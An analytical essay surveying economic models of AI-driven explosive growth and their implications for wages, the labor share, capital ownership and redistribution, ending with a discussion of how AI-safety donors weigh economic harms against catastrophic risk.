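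Davidson's model could probably be used to calculate a labor share, since it includes an economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks. The labor share would matter little for the length of takeoff, which depends mostly on research and investment. But Davidson measures takeoff by what AI can do, and output may lag behind. If physical capital and technology stayed fixed, even unlimited cognitive labor would raise world output only about fourfold in his model, because cognitive labor can't fully substitute for physical capital. AI could therefore become able to replace office workers well before output has grown enough to make them richer despite being replaced.

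Davidson listed concentration of power among his reasons to care about takeoff speed, because a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI to spread. But the model doesn't include owners, so it can't be used to study how concentrated power would become.

### Epoch's review of the arguments

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, written with support from Open Philanthropy, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Their main reasons for doubt included regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy, but they found that many objections were not quantified.

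Their leading argument makes the bottom row of the table precise. When AI can replace labor, output depends on technology and on everything else that an economy can build:

Y = A × K^β

Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

Here λ measures how much extra progress extra research brings, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Estimates for the US economy put λ/φ at about 0.32, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. If doubling all the machines doubles output, β is 1. Fixed inputs such as land push β lower, but they would have to matter a lot to push it below 0.68.

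Another of their arguments works even if technology stands still. Growth exceeds 30% a year when the cost of an AI system that does one person's work is below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost at about $15,000, from the price of chips and a guess at how much computing the brain does. On that estimate a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is ordinary for a rich country. The weak point is the assumption that AI software can match the brain's efficiency.

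This second model does imply a wage, because it treats people and AI systems as interchangeable. A person could charge no more than an AI system that does the same job. Estimating how low that wage would go requires a model of wages and ownership.

### GATE and its single household

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) joins these pieces into one simulation with three modules. The AI development module turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. The automation module turns effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do, and into a number of "digital workers" for each task. That number is the computing power assigned to the task divided by the computing power needed to match one person. The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people, capital and a fixed input such as land:

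Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is physical capital, F is the fixed input, and T combines all the labor tasks. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can add to output. Part of the output goes back into chips and research.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated just 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% required automating closer to 50–70% of tasks. In the model's default run, the world economy grew by 23% in 2027, and the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.

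World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. The optimal investment in GATE for one year was 50 times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, the OpenAI data center project that Potlogea and Ho used for comparison. They called the model's growth forecast far too aggressive and said that GATE was meant for qualitative lessons. They then extended the model to include uncertainty among investors, research benefits that investors can't capture, and workers who can't change tasks. Growth in the extended model was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

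Potlogea and Ho took the gap in investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but allowed that the model may be wrong. I think the model is more likely wrong, because investors with trillions of dollars at stake have strong reasons to notice an opportunity this large. The finding that growth rises well before full automation is more robust, because it still held with the added obstacles.

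GATE leaves out distribution by assigning everyone the same consumption. Its simulation solves for the plan that a benevolent planner would choose to maximize a representative household's consumption over time. Output must cover investment plus total consumption, which is the population times a single figure for consumption per person. Workers who lose their tasks either move to other tasks immediately and at no cost or never work again, but even the permanently jobless consume as much as everyone else.

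Epoch chose this setup to avoid arbitrary assumptions about AI markets. It left those markets, along with wages, prices and interest rates, for later work. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub noted that sufficiently complete markets would reach the same solution as the planner, ignoring research spillovers. On that assumption, the wage would equal the extra output from one more worker, and the labor share could be calculated from it. Ownership is harder to add because unequal owners would require a different model.

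### Bottlenecks and other objections

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, thought 30% growth very unlikely, mainly because an economy's growth ends up being determined by the things it does badly. Farm machinery has become far more productive, so food is cheap and farming has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up economic growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

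He and Davidson tried to put a number on this. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and becomes infinitely productive at them. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase in output. With half the tasks unlimited and the other half unchanged, the standard formula is

increase in output = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson's σ of two-thirds gives 4. To get Jones's 50% from the same formula, σ would have to be about 0.37. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks therefore comes down to one number that nobody has measured for an economy full of AI. GATE's default is about 0.6, close to Davidson's.

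Golub mainly criticized GATE for keeping this number fixed. AI that makes experienced workers more valuable today might supervise or replace them later, so he suspected that many of the model's predictions could be fragile. He also wanted the model to account for new kinds of work that might appear as old tasks disappear. He still recommended publication and praised its treatment of chips and software.

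They also disagreed about history. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise shouldn't be ruled out. Jones replied that the ratio depends on a poorly known starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, the same reasoning would make 300% plausible. History reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson conceded much of this but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way.

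Research may have its own bottlenecks. Jones noted that an AI system that needs a bigger particle collider to test its theories has to wait for one. Epoch discussed the limits on splitting research among many AI systems in a 2026 article. Such limits lower λ in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, because a hundred teams working at once make much less than a hundred times the progress of one. If λ were half as large, λ/φ would fall to 0.16 and β would have to exceed 0.84. An economy with a β of 0.8 would no longer accelerate, though one with a β of 0.9 still would. Experiments that take a fixed amount of time are worse for the forecast, because beyond some point extra researchers would add nothing until the results came in.

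Jones also wrote that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive work, a claim that has weakened a great deal since 2021. His points about physical bottlenecks and waiting times don't depend on that claim, and they remain the best reasons to doubt growth of 30%.

### When distribution changes the growth forecast

In the same exchange, Davidson suggested that average income could rise a hundredfold without new inventions if everyone consumed what people who spend $1 million a year consume now. This would take 18 years at 30% growth. Jones answered that income distributions are very durable, and that explaining enduring poverty in the US requires theories about the sources of inequality, which differ from theories about growth in average income. Davidson's replies addressed income gaps between countries but not within them.

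A model with one representative household can't show how the distribution of income affects total saving, so the simplification is harmless only if there is no such effect. Erdil and Besiroglu mentioned in passing that AI could concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, and their formula can be used to estimate how much this could matter. If people save 5% of wages and 50% of income from capital, an economy with a labor share of 60% saves 23% of its output, and growth is explosive if an AI worker costs less than about $18,000. With a labor share of 15%, the economy saves 43%, and the cost threshold rises to about $45,000. These saving rates are invented, and people who expect to be much richer might save less.

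Politics works in the other direction. Jones expected displaced workers, and the owners of businesses that AI makes obsolete, to fight changes that would take away their livelihoods. Davidson replied that if a single region allowed full automation, it would outgrow the others or they would copy it. This is a good argument that resistance would not prevent explosive growth, but a weaker one that it would not delay it. A region with 1% of world output, growing at 30% while the rest of the world grew at 3%, would need about 20 years to reach half of world output. Until then, world growth would stay well below 30% unless other regions followed. How governments treat the people who lose out could therefore shift the date of explosive growth by a decade or more.

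Investment also depends on who expects to gain. Potlogea and Ho explained GATE's very large investment figures partly by the $50 trillion a year that the world's workers earn, much of which AI would capture under full automation. GATE's planner counts only the extra output, but a private investor also profits from capturing income that used to go to workers. Competition for that income could push investment above the planner's level. Golub noted that firms in winner-take-all markets may overinvest to secure monopoly profits. But investment could fall below the planner's level if investors expect heavy taxes on those profits, which Potlogea and Ho listed among the possible reasons that actual spending is so far below GATE's figure.

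## What the same assumptions imply for wages and ownership

Davidson's takeoff model has no owners and GATE has only one household, but several economists have used the assumptions behind explosive growth to work out what people would earn. Most conclude that labor's share of income would shrink toward zero once machines could do everything, but they disagree about whether wages would rise or fall.

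### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Each worker starts with one unit of capital and produces one unit of output, of which a third goes to the owners of capital and two-thirds to wages. Output per worker (y) depends on capital per worker (k):

y = (1/3 × k^r + 2/3)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Economists call this a constant-elasticity production function because σ stays the same however much capital there is. Now capital per worker rises to 100, with no change in technology. If σ is 2, r is 1/2 and k^r is 10, so the bracket equals 4 and output is 16. If firms pay for each input according to what it adds to output, the wage rises fourfold.

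Estimating inequality from wages requires one more assumption, that the richest tenth of people receive 70% of capital income and 30% of wages. This gives them 43% of all income at the start.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output per worker | Wage | Capital share | Richest tenth's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high | 0.5% | 30% |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 33% | 43% |
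| 2 | 16 times | 4 times | 83% | 63% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 times | No change | 98% | 69% |

Wages don't fall in any row. At an elasticity of 2, the richest tenth of the population end up with 23 times their old income and the other nine-tenths with about ten times, although somebody who lives on wages alone gets only four times as much. At 0.5, the economy becomes more equal, but a hundredfold increase in capital raises output by only half.

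One of Davidson's arguments for explosive growth relies on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, so it already implies a rising capital share. Estimating inequality from there requires only data on who owns the capital.

### Korinek and Suh's threshold

In the worked example, machines become more numerous but no more capable. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) let machines become both more numerous and more capable. They rank tasks by complexity, and their preferred measure is how much computing a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task below a moving frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are gross complements, as in GATE.

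Machines spread out over the automated tasks and workers over the rest. As long as each automated task has more machines than each remaining task has workers, workers are the scarce input and earn more than machines do. When the frontier advances, the machines spread more thinly and the workers crowd into fewer tasks. The two sides are level when the automated share of tasks reaches

K / (K + L)

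where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, counted so that one machine does the work of one person. With ten machines per worker, this threshold is 10/11, or 91% of tasks. Beyond it, some people do work that machines can also do, and the wage equals what a machine earns.

Wages start to fall before that point. One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten machines per worker and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. In it, wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before automation reaches 91%. A worker in that economy would see pay rise for most of the process, so rising wages today are weak evidence that further automation will be harmless.

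Investment counteracts the fall in wages, because more machines per worker make workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and their formulas show which is faster if some tasks always remain for people. With their parameter values, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output then both grow by 18% a year. If machines take over 12% a year, wages grow by 12% and output by 18%, so workers get richer while their share of income shrinks. Above 18% a year, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse.

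They also simulated four futures, all starting with machines doing about 61% of tasks and a labor share of 66%.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
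| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while the wage stays at a bit more than a third of its starting level. Many people fear this combination from AI, and fairly standard assumptions produce it. But the wage stays flat only because the simulations hold general technology constant. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, technology improved faster and everyone's returns rose, including wages. Sufficient automation could then make growth explosive, so their most extreme growth scenario is better for workers than the simulations in the table.

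Scarce natural inputs hold wages down. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed input such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years. Labor stopped being scarce after about 25 years, even though people still had tasks that no machine could do.

They found that a society could protect wages by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or by slowing automation and giving up a growing share of potential output. When they allowed for differences between workers, an ever smaller group of superstars could earn ever higher wages while automation devalued most people's work.

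Korinek and Suh forecast wages with a model that, like GATE, has a representative household. They thanked Davidson for comments, along with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of Epoch's review of explosive growth. So people working on the growth forecasts knew by early 2024 that a similar task model could be used to forecast wages.

### Wages below subsistence

If wages fell to a third of today's level, many people in rich countries would still have enough to eat. But Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter article published by Epoch, gave a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they would within 100. He was writing about wages rather than welfare, since people could also live on dividends, public payments or charity.

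Barnett needs AI that can replace people in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that appear. He also needs at least one essential input that investment can't increase, such as land or energy, and he needs innovation to slow down eventually. His starting point is a production function like this one:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

W is land, AI workers count as labor (L), and the exponents are illustrative. If AI increases labor and capital a hundredfold while land stays fixed, the wage falls by 37%. Technology (A) would have to improve by 58% to offset this, which seems modest for an economy with a hundred times as many researchers.

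On these numbers, scarce land would take a very long time to push wages below subsistence. Cutting wages by 90% would require ten billion times as much labor and capital. Wages would fall sooner if land were harder to replace, because its share of output would then rise. But Barnett's 20-year odds depend more on the argument that companies may be able to produce AI workers much faster than the railroads, factories and roads that make work productive. If labor grows a hundredfold and nothing else does, the wage falls by 84%. Barnett acknowledged that AI could also speed up construction and research, and he thought wages might well keep rising for many years after AI became widespread.

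His long-run argument is stronger. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must therefore slow at some point, after which more AI workers would have to share a fixed stock of land and energy, as growing populations had to share farmland before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI workers would remove this lower limit if they needed less energy than a human body.

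A common reply is that people would always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning the one at which they are least bad relative to AI. Barnett accepts this but points out that the principle guarantees only that trade is worthwhile, not that wages stay above any particular level.

Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* identifies which assumptions make wages rise and which make them fall. In almost every model, full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce the labor share, so wages could rise or fall. If machines are plentiful and technology that directly helps workers does not improve, the effect on wages depends on how closely machines substitute for people and on how much output changes when labor and capital both double.

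| When labor and capital both double, output | Machines replace people easily but not perfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The middle of the left column is the worked example with an elasticity of 2. The economy no longer needs workers in that case, but wages still rise because a little complementarity remains. Perfect substitution wouldn't necessarily make workers poor either. If a robot could do a day's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that kilowatt-hour would be very valuable and its price would rise, so a firm might still pay a person a decent wage for the same job. Adding robots resembles adding people, and a larger population doesn't lower wages if capital grows in proportion.

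Barnett falls in the top right corner of the table, and he replied that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly the ones he had set out. They disagree about how likely those conditions are. Trammell noted that natural resources receive only a small share of income today, so he considers the middle row a good approximation unless the economy becomes very different from today's. An economy growing by 30% a year wouldn't stay similar to today's for long, which is a reason to take Barnett's case more seriously over a century than over a decade.

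Trammell also found that wages could collapse without a shortage of land. Capital can take the form of tools, which help people work, or robots, which could produce goods without people. Investors will move money out of tools and into robots until both earn the same return. If a third of what workers and tools produce together goes to the tools' owners, each doubling of the robots' productivity lowers wages by 29%, because workers have fewer tools. Wages avoid this fall only if technology that helps workers also improves fast enough. This is probably a more urgent danger than scarce land, since companies choose which kind of technology to develop and don't have to favor the kind that helps workers.

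He also objected to a calculation in which Korinek and Suh tried to show that wages would settle at a low level. The wage they calculated depends on what they chose to hold constant while machines become perfect substitutes. Trammell reported that Korinek agreed nothing in particular justified that choice. This criticism doesn't undermine the threshold or the race with investment. But economic theory alone isn't enough to predict how low wages would go, and the "no change" in the last row of the worked example is just as arbitrary.

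### Wages tied to the price of compute

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, found a more concrete basis for the wage. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumed that computing systems can do any job with enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He divided work into bottleneck tasks, which have to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary tasks, which don't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

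Compute eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because an economy that left some of it only to people would stop growing. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker who saves the economy a certain amount of compute earns the value of that compute. Firms may never automate some supplementary work, but this doesn't help the people who do it. Their wage has to stay below the cost of replacing them, or firms would replace them.

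The labor share is then at most H / (Q + H), which falls toward zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. On the lowest brain estimate, eight billion people perform about 8 × 10^25 calculations per second, 80,000 times as many as the computers. For the limit on the labor share to fall below 1%, computing would have to grow about eight million-fold. That would take roughly 17 years if computing grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have recently done. By this very rough estimate, the labor share could fall that far within one working life, if AI could do everything by then.

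Wages as a whole would still be higher than before AGI. Restrepo argues that people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If a small, representative group of workers did so, they would earn their old wages. In an efficient economy, moving them there can't raise output, so they must already earn at least as much outside the zone.

The argument is valid for total wages, but it doesn't guarantee wages in any particular occupation, and it assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would also need land, energy, buildings and machines, and people there would have to outbid AI companies for all of them. The same kind of competition lowers wages when investors move from tools to robots. Restrepo acknowledged the problem of other scarce inputs, but answered that the total of wages and returns to land and similar resources would still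 rise, and that people own those resources just as they own their labor. Some people do own land, but tenants would receive none of the gain in rents.

The effect on workers' pay depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is the limit, firms automate gradually, pay in each occupation changes smoothly, and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limit, people in jobs that AI can't yet do earn a large premium, but a whole occupation can lose it suddenly when a breakthrough lets AI do the last remaining task.

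Restrepo predicts that output will grow as fast as compute, or somewhat faster if AI also does research. This isn't a growth singularity, but compute growth of more than 30% a year would be enough for explosive growth as Davidson defined it. Explosive growth is therefore compatible with both a vanishing labor share and higher average wages. In such an economy, who owns the compute matters far more than wages do.

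### Who would own the machines

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something interrupts it, such as a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy taxation. The rich save more of their income and get better returns, so their wealth grows faster than everyone else's. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right after full automation.

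He was wrong about the past because capital and labor were gross complements, so the machines that the rich built raised wages rather than the capital share. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found solid evidence that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the US. Machines that can do everything would end this effect, and the owners' extra saving would keep increasing their share of income.

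The conclusion depends on a whole set of assumptions. Trammell and Patel state most of them openly.

- **Substitution.** Machines, or products made entirely by machines, can replace human work well enough that labor no longer limits production.
- **Saving.** Some people go on saving a larger part of their income than others. They don't have to be the richest at the start.
- **Returns.** Large investors keep getting better returns than small ones, mainly through private companies that the public can't invest in.
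- **Inheritance.** Fortunes pass to heirs largely intact, perhaps through trusts that stop the heirs from spending them, or the owners simply live much longer.
- **Stability.** No war, expropriation or heavy redistribution resets the distribution of wealth.

The saving assumption alone can produce a large gap in wealth. Suppose two people each own $1 million and earn 20% a year on it. One reinvests half of the return and the other a quarter. After 50 years the first has about $117 million and the second about $11.5 million, roughly a tenfold gap, and the ratio keeps growing. In the old economy, saving on this scale would have pushed the return down and wages up.

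Better returns for the rich would widen the gap further. In the US, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue because outsiders find it hard to value companies whose main asset is secret technology. But AI could reverse the trend by making such companies easier to value or by making it cheaper to pool small savings. The assumption about returns is therefore less certain than the one about saving.

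Even without a spiral, inequality would start high. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of public company stock, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. If everybody saved at the same rate and got the same return, the Gini coefficient for income could still settle around 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

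Inequality between countries would probably rise too. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment and methods that make their underused workers more productive. Once workers were no longer needed, incomes would depend on how much capital each country started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but resource owners receive only around 5% of world income today.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive and global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality contained. They add that governments would find it hard to collect, because high returns would let investors shift their wealth to low-tax countries quickly. An investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one if the return is 5%, but only a year if it is 100%.

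### Economists' objections

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questioned whether labor's share of income would fall to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, this requires capital to grow without limit. Savers will keep investing only if each new machine earns enough to cover its depreciation (the value it loses through wear or obsolescence) and to reward them for waiting. If the return falls below that level, capital stops accumulating, and its share of income might settle at 60% or 70% rather than 100%.

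In the worked example, machines initially earn 12% a year and lose 5% of their value annually, and savers require a 4% return after depreciation. At an elasticity of 2, accumulation stops when capital per worker is only 2.6 times its starting level, and the capital share is then 44%. The hundredfold increase never happens because substitution alone isn't enough to sustain accumulation.

But the example also suggests that Albrecht overstated the case by calling the zero-labor endpoint a knife-edge. If machines became more than 2.25 times as productive, their return would stay above 9% however many people built, and capital would grow forever. A wide range of productivity gains would therefore produce this result. Albrecht's point about depreciation is stronger. Rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete, and Trammell and Patel themselves cite research finding that AI chips lose 30%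 of their value each year. At that rate, machines would have to become more than 8.5 times as productive for capital to grow forever. That is still a modest improvement for AI hardware, though not for factories or power stations.

Albrecht's objection also applies to the growth forecasts. If capital stops accumulating, its accumulation can't sustain growth. Anyone who expects machines to sustain explosive growth has already assumed the high returns that Albrecht doubts, and so can't use his argument to dismiss the forecast about ownership.

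Albrecht also warned that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as labor still matters, since they would have fewer machines to work with. This is correct. In the worked example, a tax that halved the final capital stock from 100 to 50 would lower wages by 24%, but paying workers a tenth of the remaining capital income would more than make up for the loss. The warning is therefore a fairly weak argument against redistribution, though a good one against taxing capital to fund something other than payments to workers.

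Another economist, Tom Holden, pointed out that governments could tax consumption instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But they argued that ownership and political power would still become completely concentrated. Whether this concentration would be dangerous is a separate question from whether everyone could afford a good life.

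Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, doubts the substitution assumption. In a 2026 conversation with Trammell on Patel's podcast, he described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human being is involved. A doctor might leave every task to AI except telling patients their diagnosis, and patients might pay extra for that. Once automated goods became cheap, people might have enough of them and spend most of their money in the relational sector. In one of his experiments, buyers valued an art print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. The premium shrank a good deal when they learned there were 500 copies.

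Trammell replied that people don't run out of new things to want from machines. A medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that everyone would soon have enough horses, yogurt and tents, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, the variety of other goods grew enormously, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Also, people who never feel they have enough will save the most, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth and decide what the economy produces.

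Imas could answer that automation has advanced for two centuries without destroying the labor share. Trammell's explanation is that nothing has yet been automated all the way down its supply chain. Capital receives only about 50% of the value of American computers and electronics once the work that goes into the parts and machinery is counted. Trammell conceded that the first fully automated supply chains could move the overall capital share in either direction. Both seem to regard this as an unsettled question about what buyers want, and Imas pointed out that economists have hardly any data on it.

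### Taxes, owners and the workers who build AI

If the labor share does collapse, what to tax depends on which kind of capital receives the income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates AI software from the hardware it runs on and controls, such as chips and robots. Companies can copy software almost instantly but have to build hardware, so hardware becomes the bottleneck when AI can do all essential work. Its share of income then rises toward 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software go to zero.

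This matters for the token tax, a popular proposal to tax the use of AI models. It could reduce inequality a lot in the early years, when AI companies earn high profits and few people own them. Later there would be little software income to tax. Growiec and colleagues expect longer-lasting results from universal basic capital, under which everyone owns a share of the capital stock, or from a basic income funded by a tax on capital. The basic income would have to rise with capital income to keep its value. Basic capital would have to be impossible to sell, or ownership would become concentrated again.

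If people remain essential for even some tasks, however, labor becomes scarce again as AI spreads, and inequality eventually moves back toward its earlier level. A similar recovery follows the bout of automation in Korinek and Suh's model.

Growiec and colleagues are less pessimistic than Trammell and Patel in one respect. They assume that capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now, so inequality rises to that level and stops. They didn't test this assumption, and they took their figures for US inequality from Trammell and Patel, so the two works are not independent evidence about future inequality. They also considered a future in which AI systems own capital. This has the same effect on inequality among people as foreign ownership, because the income leaves the human economy.

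Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, looked at an earlier stage, when AI still needs people to build it. They divided workers into three groups. The first, such as routine coders and translators, compete with AI. The second, such as machine learning engineers, help to build AI but could also work elsewhere. The third, such as nurses and many managers, do neither, but AI makes them more productive. Once AI is productive enough to be used, and until it has taken over all the tasks in which it competes with the first group, that group's wages fall in absolute terms. Over the same range, the builders' wages grow faster than total output, and the third group's wages keep pace with output.

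The gap between builders and replaceable workers follows a simple rule:

builder's wage / replaceable worker's wage = (c × AI productivity)^(1/b)

where b is the builders' share of the cost of making AI and c is a constant. If b is one half, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the gap. The number of workers in each group doesn't appear in the formula, so retraining translators as engineers wouldn't narrow the gap between the two wages, although those who retrained would gain. A policy of training more engineers is therefore less of an answer to inequality than it sounds.

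Since total output rises, taxes can leave every worker better off. Keeping replaceable workers at their old standard of living requires a tax on builders that first rises and later falls, because the same support takes a smaller share of the builders' incomes as those incomes grow. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising. A monopoly in AI would slow adoption and narrow the wage gap, but it would leave less to share. In the early years, a tax on its profits alone wouldn't raise enough to compensate the losers.

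Jackson and Kanik's model leaves out capital, so without a monopolist all income goes to workers, and the model can't be used to study a vanishing labor share. Its results are more useful for the years before full automation, when AI could leave many people worse off while their country and their neighbors get richer.

### Where the models agree, and what separates them

The models that include capital or compute produce different wage forecasts but similar results for the labor share. If machines can do all essential work and keep accumulating, the labor share falls toward zero. Labor keeps a substantial share only if people remain essential for something, either because machines can't do it or because buyers insist on a person. None of these economists expects a collapsing labor share to make society as a whole poorer, and several expect wages to rise at least some of the time. But their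 models give little reason to expect faster growth to distribute the gains broadly by itself, since the accumulation that raises output also shifts income toward owners.

Whether the future resembles today or owners receive nearly everything depends mostly on whether the elasticity of substitution between machines and people exceeds 1. Albrecht's objection about returns and Imas's about human contact both concern how far the elasticity would rise and whether a high value would be enough to give owners nearly everything. Those who accept perfect or nearly perfect substitution still disagree about wages, mainly because they disagree about the role of inputs that nobody can produce more of. Barnett gives these inputs a large role and so predicts wages below subsistence, while Restrepo mostly leaves them out and predicts wages above today's.

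The 2,419 estimates of the elasticity are based on machines that still need people, so they can't establish its value for machines that don't. Imas proposed asking buyers of many kinds of goods and services how much more they would pay to keep a person involved in each task. That would at least measure how much work people would still want from each other if they no longer needed it.

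## The case that growth and timing matter most for preventing catastrophe

In 2015 Open Philanthropy had not looked closely at job losses from automation. By May 2016 it had a provisional view. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organization, announced that AI risk would be a major priority and explained which risks he meant. He wrote that automation might turn out very well for people but could also make inequality much worse and leave many workers with poorer jobs.

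He said he was "tentatively less likely" to work on this problem than on AI misuse or accidents because the harm would be less extreme and would probably develop gradually, and because the problem was somewhat less neglected. He added that this "could easily change" as Open Philanthropy learned more.

### What the three reasons require

Donors can leave gradual harm for later because governments can watch it happen and respond, but only if governments notice the damage while it is still small and a late remedy still works. The second condition supports the donors' focus on catastrophe, because a government that is five years late with support for the unemployed can still pay it, with arrears, while nobody can reverse an extinction.

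It is harder to reconcile gradual harm with the donors' own forecasts. Davidson's best guess is that AI will go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, and if firms replaced workers at that pace, the job losses would be sudden. Karnofsky warned that fast and unexpected progress could amplify all the risks he had described, including the economic ones. A donor can still expect gradual harm to workers by assuming that firms adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it. That assumption is plausible, but a forecast of what AI can do is little help in testing it.

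The argument about severity rests on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A donor who lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Few programs for displaced workers could match that. This holds only if the donor can change the probability by that much, and if unemployment and inequality don't themselves make a catastrophe much more likely.

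Open Philanthropy's staff treated some questions of distribution as important. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, worried that a government or company with a big lead in AI might use it against most people's interests and change who has resources and rights. He classed this as misuse, one of the two categories that Karnofsky wanted to prioritize. Extreme concentration was therefore in scope if someone caused it by abusing AI, but it would presumably count as an economic side effect if it came from saving and investment, as in Trammell and Patel's essay. The harm could be similar in size either way, which makes the boundary look less natural than it did in 2016.

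Of the three reasons, neglect is the easiest to misjudge because it depends on how broadly one defines the subject. Many economists study automation, but far fewer study economies in which machines can do everything, and research on how factory robots affect wages may not apply to that case. Karnofsky also had a practical reason to be selective, because senior staff time was scarcer than money and every new subject would have used some of it. This was a stronger excuse for a young organization than for one that directed over $1 billion in 2025.

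This argument depends mostly on how severe each harm is. A donor who cares mainly about catastrophe would still rank job losses below extinction even if the losses were sudden or hardly anyone studied them. Someone who wants to change that donor's mind therefore has to show that the distribution of gains affects the odds of catastrophe.

### When a forecast is worth paying for

Karnofsky's reasons explain why a safety donor might not study wages, but not why it would pay for research on growth and takeoff. The case for funding that research depends on the value of information. Research is useful to a donor if the result could change a decision, and more useful if the decision is important.

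Suppose a donor can fund quick work, such as safety tests for existing models, or slow work, such as training new researchers. Quick work does 10 units of good however long takeoff lasts. Slow work does 2 units if takeoff is short and 20 if it is long. If both are equally likely, slow work is the better choice, with an average of 11 units. A donor who knew the length of takeoff in advance would fund quick work if it was short and slow work if it was long, for an average of 15, so a perfect forecast is worth 4 units.

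Real forecasts are worse than that. A forecast that is right 70% of the time is worth 1.3 units, but one that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because slow work would remain the better bet whatever it predicted. Even a perfect forecast of wages would be worth nothing here, unless wages affect how much good either kind of work does.

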